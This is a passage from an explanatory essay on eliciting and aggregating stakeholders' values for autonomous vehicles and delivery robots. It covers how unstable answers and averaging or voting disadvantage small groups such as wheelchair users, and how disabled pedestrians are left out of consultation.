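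The same difficulty arose in the larger kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. Participants whose answers were stable tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The data could not show whether they had grown tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or had worked out what mattered to them, which would favour their later answers. The 153 people who were least stable, both in their answers and in the models fitted to them, were also the hardest to predict. Individual models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group, and the errors generally increased with time since training.

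The next step is to ask people who chose differently last week which answer they stand by and why. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting reasons and pointing out inconsistencies, but they did not test whether this separates the three causes. People might invent a reason when shown a contradiction. A resident who depends on the staff might also choose whichever answer she thinks they want. It would be safer to let her revise her answer in private, after a few days, and to keep both answers on record.

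### Why errors fall harder on small groups

Suppose researchers survey 400 pedestrians without disabilities and 20 wheelchair users, and 60% of each group reject a verdict. For a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

This gives about 5 percentage points for the 400 and 21 for the 20. The developer can be fairly confident that most of the larger group object, because the plausible range is 55% to 65%. For the wheelchair users it is 39% to 81%, so the same 60% does not even establish a majority. (The formula is only approximate for so few people.)

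Unstable answers make this worse. If everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the measured rejection rate will average 0.14 + 0.72 × the true rate. To recover the true rate, the developer has to subtract 0.14 and divide by 0.72, which also widens the margin of error.

| Respondents | Margin with steady answers | Margin with 86% stability |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±5 points | ±7 points |
| 20 | ±21 points | ±30 points |

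The instability is the same in both groups, but it costs the larger one about 2 points and the smaller one about 9.

Asking each person on three separate days and using the majority answer cuts the chance of recording their less usual view from 14% to about 5%, provided the lapses are independent. The margin for the 20 wheelchair users then falls to about 24 points, but it cannot fall below 21 unless more people take part. If the 20 people are everyone affected, such as all the residents of a small care home, there is no wider group to estimate, and repeating the question removes most of the remaining error.

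Asking the same question repeatedly also gives a small group some protection against having its objections dismissed. If the wheelchair user rejects the same verdict on four separate days, a developer will find it hard to call her objection noise, as they might if she had objected only once. The developer also should not disqualify her for one reversal, since nine in ten participants in the second kidney experiment changed at least one answer.

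### When unstable answers are still useful

When a person's answers vary, the logistic formula can be used to estimate how much more she values one option than another. If she always chooses A, we can infer only that she values A much more than B. If she chooses A 86% of the time, the estimated difference is ln(0.86/0.14), or about 1.8. Because she sometimes chooses B, the estimate doesn't keep growing with every repetition, as it did with the repeated answers about the adapted van.

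The kidney data partly support this view, since a plain weighted sum predicted about nine in ten answers even though people's judgements were not perfectly steady. The view holds when lapses go in both directions and mostly affect close decisions, when people's values stay the same during the survey, and when there are enough answers to average. More answers will not correct a lapse that always goes the same way. If undecided participants keep favouring the pedestrian most like themselves, and few of them use wheelchairs, a larger survey will only make the developer more confident in a biased model.

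Whether one survey is enough also depends on what the model is for. Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey is adequate where 80% to 90% stability is good enough, or where people's preferences are likely to be clear. They would not base a kidney allocation policy on a survey that asked each question only once, and the same caution seems right for a car that has to choose between an ambulance and a pedestrian.

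## What happens when stakeholders disagree?

Suppose the developer has fitted each stakeholder's model well, and a car holds up an ambulance to spare a wheelchair user's adapted van. The car's choice is acceptable under the wheelchair user's model but unacceptable under the patient's. Both people would give the same answers next week, so more data won't settle the disagreement.

A developer who is only testing the car can leave the disagreement unresolved and report that the trace passes on one model and fails on the other. A car on the road has to either move over or stay where it is, so someone has to turn the two views into one decision. The developer can average the models, count each model's output as a vote on each case, compare arguments built from each party's rules, or keep the models separate and ask the stakeholders to negotiate the cases where the models differ.

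### Averaging the models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, averaged models of about 1.3 million people's preferences. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare when a fatal crash is unavoidable. These people had made 18 million comparisons, or roughly 14 each. The method learns a set of weights for each person, then averages the weights across people to form one summary model. When a car meets a dilemma, the summary model predicts how society would rank the options, and a voting rule picks the winner. The team intended this only for cases where there is no technical solution and the law doesn't determine what the car should do.

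The choice of voting rule makes almost no difference to the outcome. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their statistical assumptions, most common voting rules would select whichever option scores highest in the summary model. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the analysis to other definitions of when one option beats another, including majority preference, and again found many well-known rules that select the dominant option. The averaging step therefore largely decides the outcome, and a minority that loses there cannot recover in the vote.

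Averaging can also reduce the influence of people who answer inconsistently. The statistical model fits their answers with small weights, which move the average less. A care-home resident who feels torn will therefore count for less than one who is certain, unless the developer first rescales everyone's weights to the same overall size.

### What a minority wins

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how often a minority prevails under averaging. They imagined a population of two groups, with identical values within each group, and looked only at cases where the groups disagree.

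The result is easiest to see as a drawing in which an arrow represents each person's values. The further right the arrow points, the more the person values getting the ambulance through quickly, and the further up it points, the more she values keeping cars away from people on the pavement. Every arrow has the same length, so only its direction matters.

The difference between two manoeuvres is also an arrow. If the first manoeuvre is quicker but leaves less clearance, the arrow points right and down. A person prefers the first manoeuvre when this arrow is within 90 degrees of the arrow that represents her values. If difference arrows are equally likely to point in any direction, two people disagree on a share of comparisons equal to the angle between their own arrows divided by 180 degrees.

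If 70% of people care only about speed (an arrow pointing right) and 30% care only about clearance (an arrow pointing up), the average arrow goes 0.7 to the right and 0.3 up. It is 23.2 degrees above the majority's arrow, or 23.2/90 of the way to the minority's, so the minority wins about 26% of disputes. The minority gets its way only when the car's gain in clearance is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times its loss in speed.

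Suppose instead that the minority also dislikes what the majority wants, perhaps because fast traffic frightens it, and the two arrows are 150 degrees apart. The minority's arrow now points 0.87 left and 0.5 up. The average points 0.7 − 0.26 = 0.44 right and 0.15 up, an angle of 18.8 degrees, so the minority wins 18.8/150 of disputes, or about 12.5%. Its share falls because the part of its arrow that points against the majority only shortens the average, and the average's length doesn't affect any choice.

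The same calculation works for smaller groups:

| Angle between the groups' values | Comparisons on which they disagree | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 3% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% | 2.9% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 2.0% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

When the groups nearly agree, averaging gives the minority close to its proportional share of disputes, but the minority wins fewer as disagreement grows. The last column is probably the most relevant to wheelchair users, who are far fewer than 30% of road users in most places. Even an exactly proportional method would decide only 3% of disputes in favor of a 3% minority.

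These percentages don't predict what would happen on a real street, where some trade-offs come up more often than others. If cars often have to choose between saving the ambulance a lot of time and leaving slightly more clearance, the minority will win even less often than in the table. People within a real group also have different values. Feffer and colleagues gave each group uniform values to simplify the analysis, and argued that the problem remains when values vary within a group.

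### When people exaggerate

So far, we have assumed that everyone reports their values honestly. In the 90-degree example, suppose the majority pretends to want cars closer to the pavement and reports an arrow that goes 0.90 to the right and 0.43 down. The vertical part of the average is 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is zero. The average now points straight to the right, as the majority's true values do, and the minority gains nothing.

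Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always find such a report, whatever the minority does. In an equilibrium, where each group's report is the best reply to the other's, the majority wins every dispute. For a 30% minority, an equilibrium exists whenever the groups' true values are less than about 155 degrees apart, as in both examples above. Beyond that angle there is no equilibrium, so at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

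The minority can exaggerate too, but it gains much less. If the majority stays honest, the minority can turn the average by at most 25.4 degrees. This would raise its share of disputes from 26% to 28% in the first example and from 12.5% to 17% in the second.

The proof assumes that people report their weights directly and know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. A participant who compares pairs of options instead cannot set her weights so precisely. But a drivers' association could still advise its members to pick the one with less clearance whenever two options have similar delays, which would push the average in the direction they want.

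### Voting on each case

A developer can also keep each person's model separate and have the models vote on every decision. The best-documented example is *WeBuildAI*, for which Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. When shops and canteens call with surplus food, a dispatcher chooses a non-profit organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, a dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations. Dispatchers tended to choose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

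The charity wanted an algorithm that would suggest recipients, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against driving distance. Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants: the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. Fifteen completed every individual session. The people who eat the food did not take part because, Lee and colleagues explained, they rarely know how it reaches them and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

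Each participant built a model in stages:

1. They answered 40 to 50 randomly generated comparisons between two possible recipients. The recipients differed in travel time, size, local poverty and income, access to fresh food, and how recently and how often they had received donations. An algorithm fitted a weighted sum to the answers.
2. Those who wanted to could also write their own scoring rule, giving points to each factor, and test it on a few examples. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the first model.
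3. They saw both models as unlabelled graphs, along with the cases on which the two disagreed, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten of the fifteen chose the model learned from their comparisons, and five chose the rule they had written.

Writing a rule and comparing cases could produce different values from the same person. One employee's written rule favoured poor areas, but her comparisons put more weight on travel time, because the concrete cases reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model based on her comparisons. A participant who never saw the two models side by side could easily have chosen the wrong one to represent her in the vote.

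For each donation, every model ranks all the recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings using the *Borda rule*. With four options, a model's first choice gets three points, the second two, the third one and the last none, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose seven models rank four food pantries A, B, C, D, and three models rank them B, C, D, A. Pantry A gets 7 × 3 = 21 points, and B gets 7 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 23. The minority's favourite wins because the majority ranks it second, while the minority ranks A last.

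However, if C and D are closed that day, A wins by seven points to three, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The Borda rule therefore gives power to whoever chooses the options. When there are only two options, it becomes a simple majority vote, which gives a minority nothing. An oracle that has to pass or fail a trace has only two options, so a united group of 30% would lose every disputed verdict, whereas averaging gave it 12.5%.

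### How the charity's stakeholders shared the votes

All but one of the participants thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. Lee and colleagues averaged the shares they suggested:

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

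Participants gave the staff the most weight because the staff ran the service and knew it best, so one employee had about five times the influence of one recipient organisation. Weighting votes by knowledge is sensible, but here it gave the most votes to the group that already had the most power. If a town let participants weight votes on driverless cars by knowledge of the technology, the manufacturer would probably have far more influence than a wheelchair user.

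Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality (Gini index, where 0 is equal and 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
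| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

On these figures, the algorithm shared the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas without lengthening the drives. But the test was a simulation that checked opening hours and the type of food each organisation accepted, and real organisations also refuse donations or fail to answer the phone. A program that chose recipients at random scored 32 on the Gini index, so much of the improvement in equality may come from not calling the same few places. Lee and colleagues did not compare the vote with a formula written by the staff alone, so the results don't show how much the other stakeholders' models contributed.

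The disagreement was also fairly mild. Every group's average model ranked distance among its three most important factors, and every group favoured recipients in greater need. They differed mainly over how to balance these factors. This corresponds to a small angle in the drawing, where averaging still treats a minority reasonably well. Lee and colleagues thought it would be virtually impossible for an individual to gain by manipulating their own model, because the model would affect so many unpredictable decisions. But they said this needed testing in practice, and that strongly polarised groups might need public deliberation as well as a vote.

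The voting system probably never went into regular use. Lee and colleagues planned to deploy it, but in a lecture on the project, co-author Procaccia (2026) still presents only the results on historical data. The charity now uses a tool called Suggested Nonprofits. *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, a page by Food Rescue Hero, the organisation that runs the software, credits a partnership with Lee and another researcher for identifying the important factors. It describes a ranking that removes unsuitable recipients and then moves up those that are nearby or have not had food recently, but does not mention individual models or a vote. The ranking omits local food insecurity because the data have geographical gaps, so the tool seems to have lost some of the measures of need that the participants had weighed.

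The current tool may still help the neglected organisations. Writing for Food Rescue Hero, Ridge says in *People Over Algorithms* that deliveries to the quarter of sites that received the fewest have doubled since the tool's launch. This is the provider's own figure, with no comparison group, and sites with unusually few deliveries would tend to recover somewhat anyway.

### Arguing from each party's rules

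Jiminy, a proposed moral adviser for machines, would resolve disagreements between stakeholders by argument instead of by vote. Each stakeholder supplies rules, and a program builds arguments from them and works out which arguments hold up against the others. One person's argument can therefore defeat a position held by thousands if nobody can answer it.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) gives the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The house could do nothing, tell the parents or call the police. The law requires it to call the police. Under the parents' rules, the house should tell them and, once it has, should not call the police. Under the manufacturer's rules, it should not report customers unless the law requires it. The teenager's one argument is that smoking for a medical purpose is not illegal.

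The later version of the system, which Liao, Pardo and colleagues, in *The Jiminy Advisor*, describe, has three ways of resolving such a dilemma. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that Jiminy tries them in order. In the smart home, they might work like this:

1. Jiminy checks how the stakeholders' arguments bear on one another. If the evidence shows medical use, the teenager's argument defeats the law's, and nobody is left asking for the police. If it shows recreational use, the teenager's argument fails and the conflict remains.
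2. Jiminy combines rules from different stakeholders into new arguments. The manufacturer objects to a report only if the law does not require one, and the law's own rules say that it does. The manufacturer's objection therefore disappears, but the parents still object.
3. Jiminy applies a rule that says whose view prevails in this kind of situation. "The parents decide unless somebody is in danger" would keep the police away. "The law comes before the family" would bring them to the door.

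The outcome of the hardest conflicts therefore depends on the priority rules, which the system does not produce itself. *The Jiminy Advisor* takes these rules as given and says in a footnote that their source depends on the domain. In practice, the developer or the buyer would probably write them unless somebody else had a right to. The 2018 version instead used a ranking of values, also taken as given, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. With that ranking, one standard method of comparing sets of values led to calling the police, while another left the two outcomes tied.

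The teenager, who has the most to lose, can win by raising a fact or an exception nobody has considered. If that fails, he has no influence over the priorities. The wheelchair user would be in the same position. Her point about the ramp would be heard however few people shared it, which a vote does not guarantee, but somebody would have to be able to write it as a formal rule. Jiminy can also show her which stakeholder's rule defeated hers, so she would at least know whom to argue with. Liao and colleagues present the system as a conceptual framework and do not report a trial with stakeholders.

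### Keeping the models separate

If each stakeholder keeps a separate model, as Akintunde and colleagues propose, the developer can run every model on the same traces and list the traces on which the verdicts differ. For example, the wheelchair user and the patient might agree on ninety traces out of a hundred, and eight of the other ten might involve a car mounting the pavement.

Lee and colleagues showed the charity's participants one another's models. One employee saw that travel time mattered less to the volunteers than she had expected, and began to question her own view of it. Eight participants said they were reassured to find that they shared principles with the others. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her.

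Negotiation can also produce an option that none of the models contained and that averaging their answers could not suggest. The wheelchair user and the patient might both accept a car that mounts the pavement at walking pace after sounding a warning, or ask the city to keep one lane clear. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* similarly uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that participation based on individual preferences may hinder social and distributive justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part.

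Negotiation can fail, and what happens if it does affects the bargaining from the start. A manufacturer that may keep the car's present behaviour until everybody agrees has little reason to compromise, but if the car may not mount pavements in the meantime, the manufacturer has a reason to make the wheelchair user a better offer. An organiser who wants to help the weaker party should therefore settle what applies until there is agreement before anyone looks at a trace. Whether the developer has to respect the agreement is a separate matter.

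### Protecting a minority, and what it costs

When negotiation has not produced the single rule a developer needs, several methods can protect a minority better than averaging does. The following example uses invented scores out of 10, with a majority of 70% of the population and a minority of 30%.

| What the car does | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
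| Drives onto the pavement at once | 10 | 1 | 7.3 |
| Waits for people to move, then creeps onto the pavement | 7 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Stays in its lane | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |

The average favours driving onto the pavement at once, which the minority considers almost the worst thing a car could do.

**Maximising the worst-off group's score** leads to the cautious manoeuvre, because the lowest scores in the three rows are 1, 6 and 2. This method protects a group of any size, even one of 3%. But it assumes that a 6 from one group means the same as a 6 from another, and it would impose a large loss on most people to spare a few a slightly larger one. Groups can also change the result by exaggerating. If the minority claims that the cautious manoeuvre deserves only a 1, the lowest scores become 1, 1 and 2, and the car stays in its lane. Feffer and colleagues warn that a related method, which minimises the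 worst-off group's regret, may also be open to strategic voting. Somebody also has to define the groups, and an average for "disabled pedestrians" could hide the needs of a blind pedestrian where they differ from a wheelchair user's.

**A lottery could choose whose model decides.** If the car picks one person's model at random for each decision, the minority wins 30% of disputes in the long run, however strongly the groups disagree. Nobody gains by lying, because a false report could only make the car follow values that person doesn't hold. Feffer and colleagues point out that this solves the problems they found with averaging, but that economists have called it unattractive for leaving too much to chance. In the example, the car never chooses the cautious manoeuvre, because that is nobody's favourite. A wheelchair user at a crossing also could not know whether the next car would follow her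 values or a hurried driver's. Drawing one model for the whole fleet would make the cars predictable, but it would leave a 70% chance that the minority gets nothing.

Feffer and colleagues also considered taking the median of each weight instead of the average. With the median, a single person cannot gain by lying, but in their two-group model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

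**One option is to give more weight to those who bear the harm.** Each member of the minority could count as more than one person, because a car on the pavement can injure them, while most of the majority only risk a delay. In the example, the cautious manoeuvre wins if each counts as about 1.4 to 3.9 people. Below that range the car drives straight onto the pavement, and above it the car stays in its lane. The weight therefore decides the outcome, and there is no neutral way to set it. The charity's participants showed that a group can agree on unequal weights, but they based theirs on roles and knowledge, not on exposure to harm, and their numbers would not transfer to a street in any case. *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) makes the broader criticism that participatory approaches to AI remain largely tied to their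 context, which limits their use elsewhere.

People on both sides of a disagreement can be at risk of harm. The patient in the ambulance has no more say over the car's design than the wheelchair user does, and may die if the car stays in its lane. Giving extra weight to people at risk helps both of them against a driver who wants to avoid scratching his car, but it doesn't settle the conflict between the patient and the wheelchair user.

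The parties could **allow a veto**, letting each group strike out any manoeuvre that it scores below 3. The minority would then remove the first row and the majority the third, leaving the cautious manoeuvre. A veto is probably the strongest protection for a very small group, because it does not depend on numbers. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a group can get its favourite by striking out everything else. The parties could limit vetoes to a short list of outcomes agreed in advance, such as driving at a person who cannot move away, and vote on everything else. Even then, on a street too narrow for the cautious manoeuvre, the two groups may between them veto every remaining option. The car still has to do something, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on what it does in that case.

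## Who is left out, and what does it take to include them?

A veto protects a group only if the organiser has recognised it as a party and some of its members take part. Projects in the earlier sections often did not meet both conditions. The people who ate Pittsburgh's rescued food had no model of their own in the vote, and the researchers who asked people on a campus to rate traffic scenes did not report whether any of the raters was disabled.

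Delivery robots are a good example of how people get left out. Disabled pedestrians share the pavement with these robots whether or not they order anything, and since 2019 several pedestrians have publicly described the problems they had with them.

### The robot on the kerb ramp

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street on campus. A knee-high Starship Technologies robot was standing on the kerb ramp (the short slope up to the pavement) on the far side. In her account for CityLab (2019), the robot did not move as the walk signal ended, and she was still in the road when the traffic light turned green. She climbed the kerb beside the ramp. Climbing a kerb jolts her painfully, and she could have got stuck halfway up.

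She described this on Twitter, and less than two hours later the university announced that it had paused testing (*Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*, The Pitt News, 2019). The next day a Starship spokesman apologised. He said the robots were meant to wait behind the ramp and that the cause was a mapping error at that intersection. The company had corrected it and was checking the other intersections.

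Starship also sent a statement to The Spoon, printed in *Starship's robots pulled from University of Pittsburgh after accessibility incident*. The company said it had reviewed its footage and "confirmed that Emily was able to access passage onto the sidewalk". This is compatible with her account, since she did reach the sidewalk, but Starship held the recording and chose which fact to report from it. The trace would pass an oracle that checks only whether the pedestrian gets across, but fail one that checks whether she could use the ramp or was still in the road when the lights changed.

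The robots came back on Friday of the same week. Martines reports in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* that Starship had changed the robots' routes "where necessary" to leave more space at crossings, and that people would supervise the tests. The university asked people to email further feedback to the company.

A corrected map could not have solved the whole problem. Heather Tomko, who also uses a wheelchair, told The Pitt News that a robot in the middle of the pavement had blocked her earlier the same day. A third wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, had reported a blocked pavement earlier that month. The three reports came within weeks of each other and concerned a fleet of about 25 robots. Ackerman doubted that the robots had anywhere suitable to wait at a crossing, so her objection was to the design. Moving a waiting point on the map would resolve her objection only if a suitable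 place existed.

Starship had consulted disabled people before the incident. Its spokesman cited "positive and thorough" testing with Guide Dogs, Disability Rights UK and the Royal National Institute of Blind People. All three are British and two work on sight loss, so the testing could have missed problems a wheelchair user would face at an American crossing. In Pittsburgh, a neighbourhood organisation had hosted a meeting in August where residents could raise concerns with Starship's staff, but the robots were not yet travelling on their own, so residents had little to judge. TribLIVE reported after the incident that nobody had yet asked the organisation for further input.

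### What has changed since 2019

Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) describes several changes to the company's delivery robots. They now recognise wheelchairs and become more cautious near them. A human operator also helps to watch, and reverses the robot out of the way if it meets a wheelchair on a narrow path. At crossings, the robots wait away from the button. Sight-loss charities had the company replace a pale yellow flag with a bright orange one. The robots would need to recognise a white cane to announce themselves to its user, but they still cannot do so reliably.

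These are the company's own claims, and two of them are less reassuring than they seem. Starship reports that guide dogs treat its robots like any other street furniture. Girma (2020), who is Deafblind, described meeting a delivery robot when she was with her guide dog. The dog relaxed and sat down, consistent with Starship's claim, but the robot stayed where it was and blocked her way. Starship also says that 25% of its regular UK customers are disabled or live with someone who is. About a quarter of the UK population is disabled by the official definition, and more people live with someone who is, so disabled households are probably under-represented among its customers. The figure also describes only customers, who are not necessarily the people whose path the robots block.

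Chicago has the most public record of complaints. About 100 robots from two companies, Coco and Serve, operate there under a pilot scheme that ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts. CBS News found that obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a pavement or crosswalk, was the biggest theme in the feedback attached to a petition for a pause. The petition had more than 4,600 signatures by October 2026, CBS News reported in *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve of biometric privacy violations*. On 31 August a group of Coco's robots crowded a pavement as they left their station. Coco apologised and blamed a "deployment error", ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). As in Pittsburgh, the event was explained as a local fault.

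The petition's signatories are self-selected, and most may well not be disabled. The petition is good evidence that robots obstruct pavements in Chicago but weak evidence of how often they stop a wheelchair user. Reports from elsewhere are less alarming. In Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, the official who manages the robots in Santa Monica called complaints "pretty infrequent".

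A small group can suffer a high rate of harm and still produce few complaints. Suppose that 100,000 pedestrians pass a robot, 1% of them use wheelchairs, and the robots block one wheelchair user in twenty. If one in ten of the 50 people blocked complains, the city receives five complaints per 100,000 encounters and may reasonably think the robots are doing well. To work out the rate of harm among wheelchair users, it would need to know how many of them met a robot.

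The companies argue that their robots can also help disabled people. Coco's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that old pavements in part of Los Angeles have 14-inch kerbs and missing ramps, which the company's data can map. The robots also send the positions of obstacles to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. This data could be valuable, and a consultant interviewed by Next City considers missing pavements and poor ramps a bigger barrier than the robots. But better directions for blind people do not help a wheelchair user when a robot blocks a ramp, so an ethical model should score the benefit and the harm separately.

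### Where people drop out

A company that surveys its customers will miss many of the people its robots obstruct. Tomko could not have used the service, because the robots' compartments were several feet below her reach, so a survey of its users would have missed her too. Even elected officials can be overlooked. In Glendale, California, the robots appeared without warning, and councillors did not at first know which company had sent them, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*.

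Recruitment also leaves people out, because an online panel or a campus noticeboard reaches those who are already used to taking part in studies. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers instead walked alongside delivery robots and interviewed the people they met, including sanitation workers, leaflet distributors and elderly people collecting recyclables. They observed people passively making room for the robots, the kind of adjustment that never becomes a complaint. But this method cannot reach wheelchair users who have begun to avoid the street, so organisers need to look for them elsewhere, perhaps through a disability organisation.

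Equal payment can still leave some participants with a loss, because attending costs them more. Suppose an organiser pays $25 an hour for a two-hour session. A wheelchair user spends another hour travelling each way and pays a personal assistant $20 an hour for all four hours. She receives $50 and spends $80, so she loses $30, while a student who lives next door keeps the whole $50.

The format of participation can exclude people who are willing to take part and have the time. A complaint form that requires a photograph of the robot will stop many blind people from reporting it, and a Deaf person needs an interpreter at a public meeting.

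Some people keep quiet because speaking is risky. Ackerman, for example, criticised a project of the university where she was studying. A care-home resident may worry about the staff who wash and feed her, and a parent whom a child-welfare agency is scoring has still more to lose. Police in Philadelphia cited Carolyn Marvin, 78, for disorderly conduct after she refused to let a delivery robot pass (Hindustan Times, *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*). She had been blocking robots on purpose for months, so her case differs from that of someone who is stuck. Still, Pennsylvania law classes the robots as pedestrians, and people may not know that it also requires the robots to give way to them.

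Finally, a wheelchair user who does come may be the only one there. If eight other residents and two company engineers all think a ten-second wait is trivial, she has to explain what it is like to wait ten seconds in a traffic lane, and she may decide not to.

These losses multiply. In a hypothetical district with 200 wheelchair users, if 60% hear of a consultation, 30% of those can afford to come, half of those can use the materials, and two-thirds of those are willing to object aloud, the organiser hears from 12 people. Doubling the share who can afford to come raises this to 24. If everyone who comes can also use the materials, it rises to 48. Even a good measure can therefore look disappointing when the other barriers remain.

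### What people raised once somebody asked

In *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk*, Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues (2021) drew on their own experiences and on 24 interviews with disabled residents, activists, government officials, operators and developers, focusing mainly on Pittsburgh and Seattle. They found that cities had welcomed delivery robots and rental scooters partly to meet sustainability goals, but that the devices created obstacles for disabled people. Developers had been thinking about how to share the pavement, and the interviews also raised the question of who had let the machines onto it and on what terms. Bennett and colleagues therefore asked for more democratic oversight when cities procure such services and for attention to upkeep after the launch, neither of which can be achieved by changing where a robot waits.

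*Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) brought people with mobility disabilities together with people who build robots, to explore each group's views and then how the two could collaborate. Disabled participants felt that they would have to compete with the robots for space. Practitioners said their industry often deals with accessibility only after something has gone wrong, which fits the events in Pittsburgh. A meeting like this has an advantage over a complaint because the engineer can explain what the sensors can detect, and the wheelchair user can say at once whether that would have helped.

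What people want from a robot can change as they use it. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind participants who used a guide robot over three weeks became steadily more willing to have it ask other people to move. In the third week, the robot repeatedly got stuck at a slanted wall, and participants had to call for help and explain the problem. Several said afterwards that they would feel uncomfortable asking strangers for this help on a real street, especially because the robot was heavy. A single session in the first week would have recorded more reluctance to have the robot ask people to move, and might have missed the problem at the wall. Participants' growing willingness to have the robot ask also matters to other pedestrians, because someone in a wheelchair may not be able to move when asked.

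In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held a series of deliberative discussions about language model outputs with four historically under-represented groups in the United States. They concluded that discussing concrete outputs helps bring out norms that people hold but have not put into words. This supports showing people traces before asking them for rules. However, the participants were discussing text, while an encounter at a kerb ramp also involves physical danger and leaves only a few seconds to react.

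Evidence from people with dementia is harder to use. Potential users and carers in Barcelona helped to define the ALMI care robot's tasks, but they do not appear to have decided what it should do when somebody on the floor refuses help. People with dementia may have much to say about a machine asking them the same question when they are frightened, but the organisers have to present that situation to them.

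### Comparing the measures

None of these studies set out to compare one way of including people with another, so the evidence for most practical measures is indirect.

| Measure | Whom it helps | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and expenses | People who would lose money by coming | Strong on cost, weak on the quality of feedback | May reduce means-tested benefits |
| Community organisations as partners | People who ignore a company's invitation | A two-year project in Montréal | May favour an organisation's active members |
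| Translation and accessible materials | People who could not judge the trace at all | Obvious for access, uncertain for the verdict | New wording may change the answer |
| Separate sessions before mixed ones | People who would be outnumbered | Mostly indirect | Developers may not hear the reasons |
| Trained facilitators | People whom others interrupt or hurry | Indirect, from studies of discussion | May steer people towards agreement |
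| Supported decision-making | People with dementia or learning disabilities | Well established in law, little tested for robots | The supporter's view may replace the person's |
| Chosen advocates | People who cannot come or fear to speak | Mostly practical experience | May drift from the views of those they represent |
| Deliberate over-sampling | Small groups | Follows from the arithmetic | Does not by itself give the group more power |

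The Montréal project is the most substantial one involving community organisations. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two years of work with 30 of them on images of public spaces. The communities defined 634 concepts, which the project grouped into six criteria, and participants compared pairs of images 37,710 times. Mushkani used the comparisons to tune a program that generates images. In a later workshop, residents preferred the tuned version in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. The tuned version therefore won 70% of the judgements that expressed a preference, but only a third of all judgements.

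This shows that organisations can sustain a large project and that the preferences had some effect, but not what an ordinary panel would have achieved in the same time. Reducing 634 concepts to six criteria also puts about a hundred concepts under each on average, so a specific statement such as "a robot must not wait on the ramp" could be lost under "accessibility". An organiser can guard against this by keeping the original statements as test cases.

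Another of Mushkani's studies is relevant to the choice between separate and mixed sessions. After interviews, 28 residents rated and ranked images of streets and discussed them in small groups. Structured discussion brought people closer on some criteria but left other disagreements in place. Participants may move closer because they have learned something or because they feel outnumbered, and the final ratings look the same either way. Organisers can tell more if each person answers privately before and after the discussion. If only the wheelchair users change their answers in mixed groups, and they change back a week later, the discussion probably put pressure on them. Holding a session for wheelchair users first lets them compare experiences and find out that the blocked ramp was a problem for others too.

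Random samples can also miss small groups, which over-sampling helps correct. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none (0.99¹⁰⁰). An organiser would need to sample 2,000 people to expect 20 wheelchair users, but could instead recruit 20 directly. If the developer then weights the answers to match the population, those 20 people again count for only 1% of the average. The organiser should therefore report their verdicts separately, and the parties still have to agree how much weight to give a minority.

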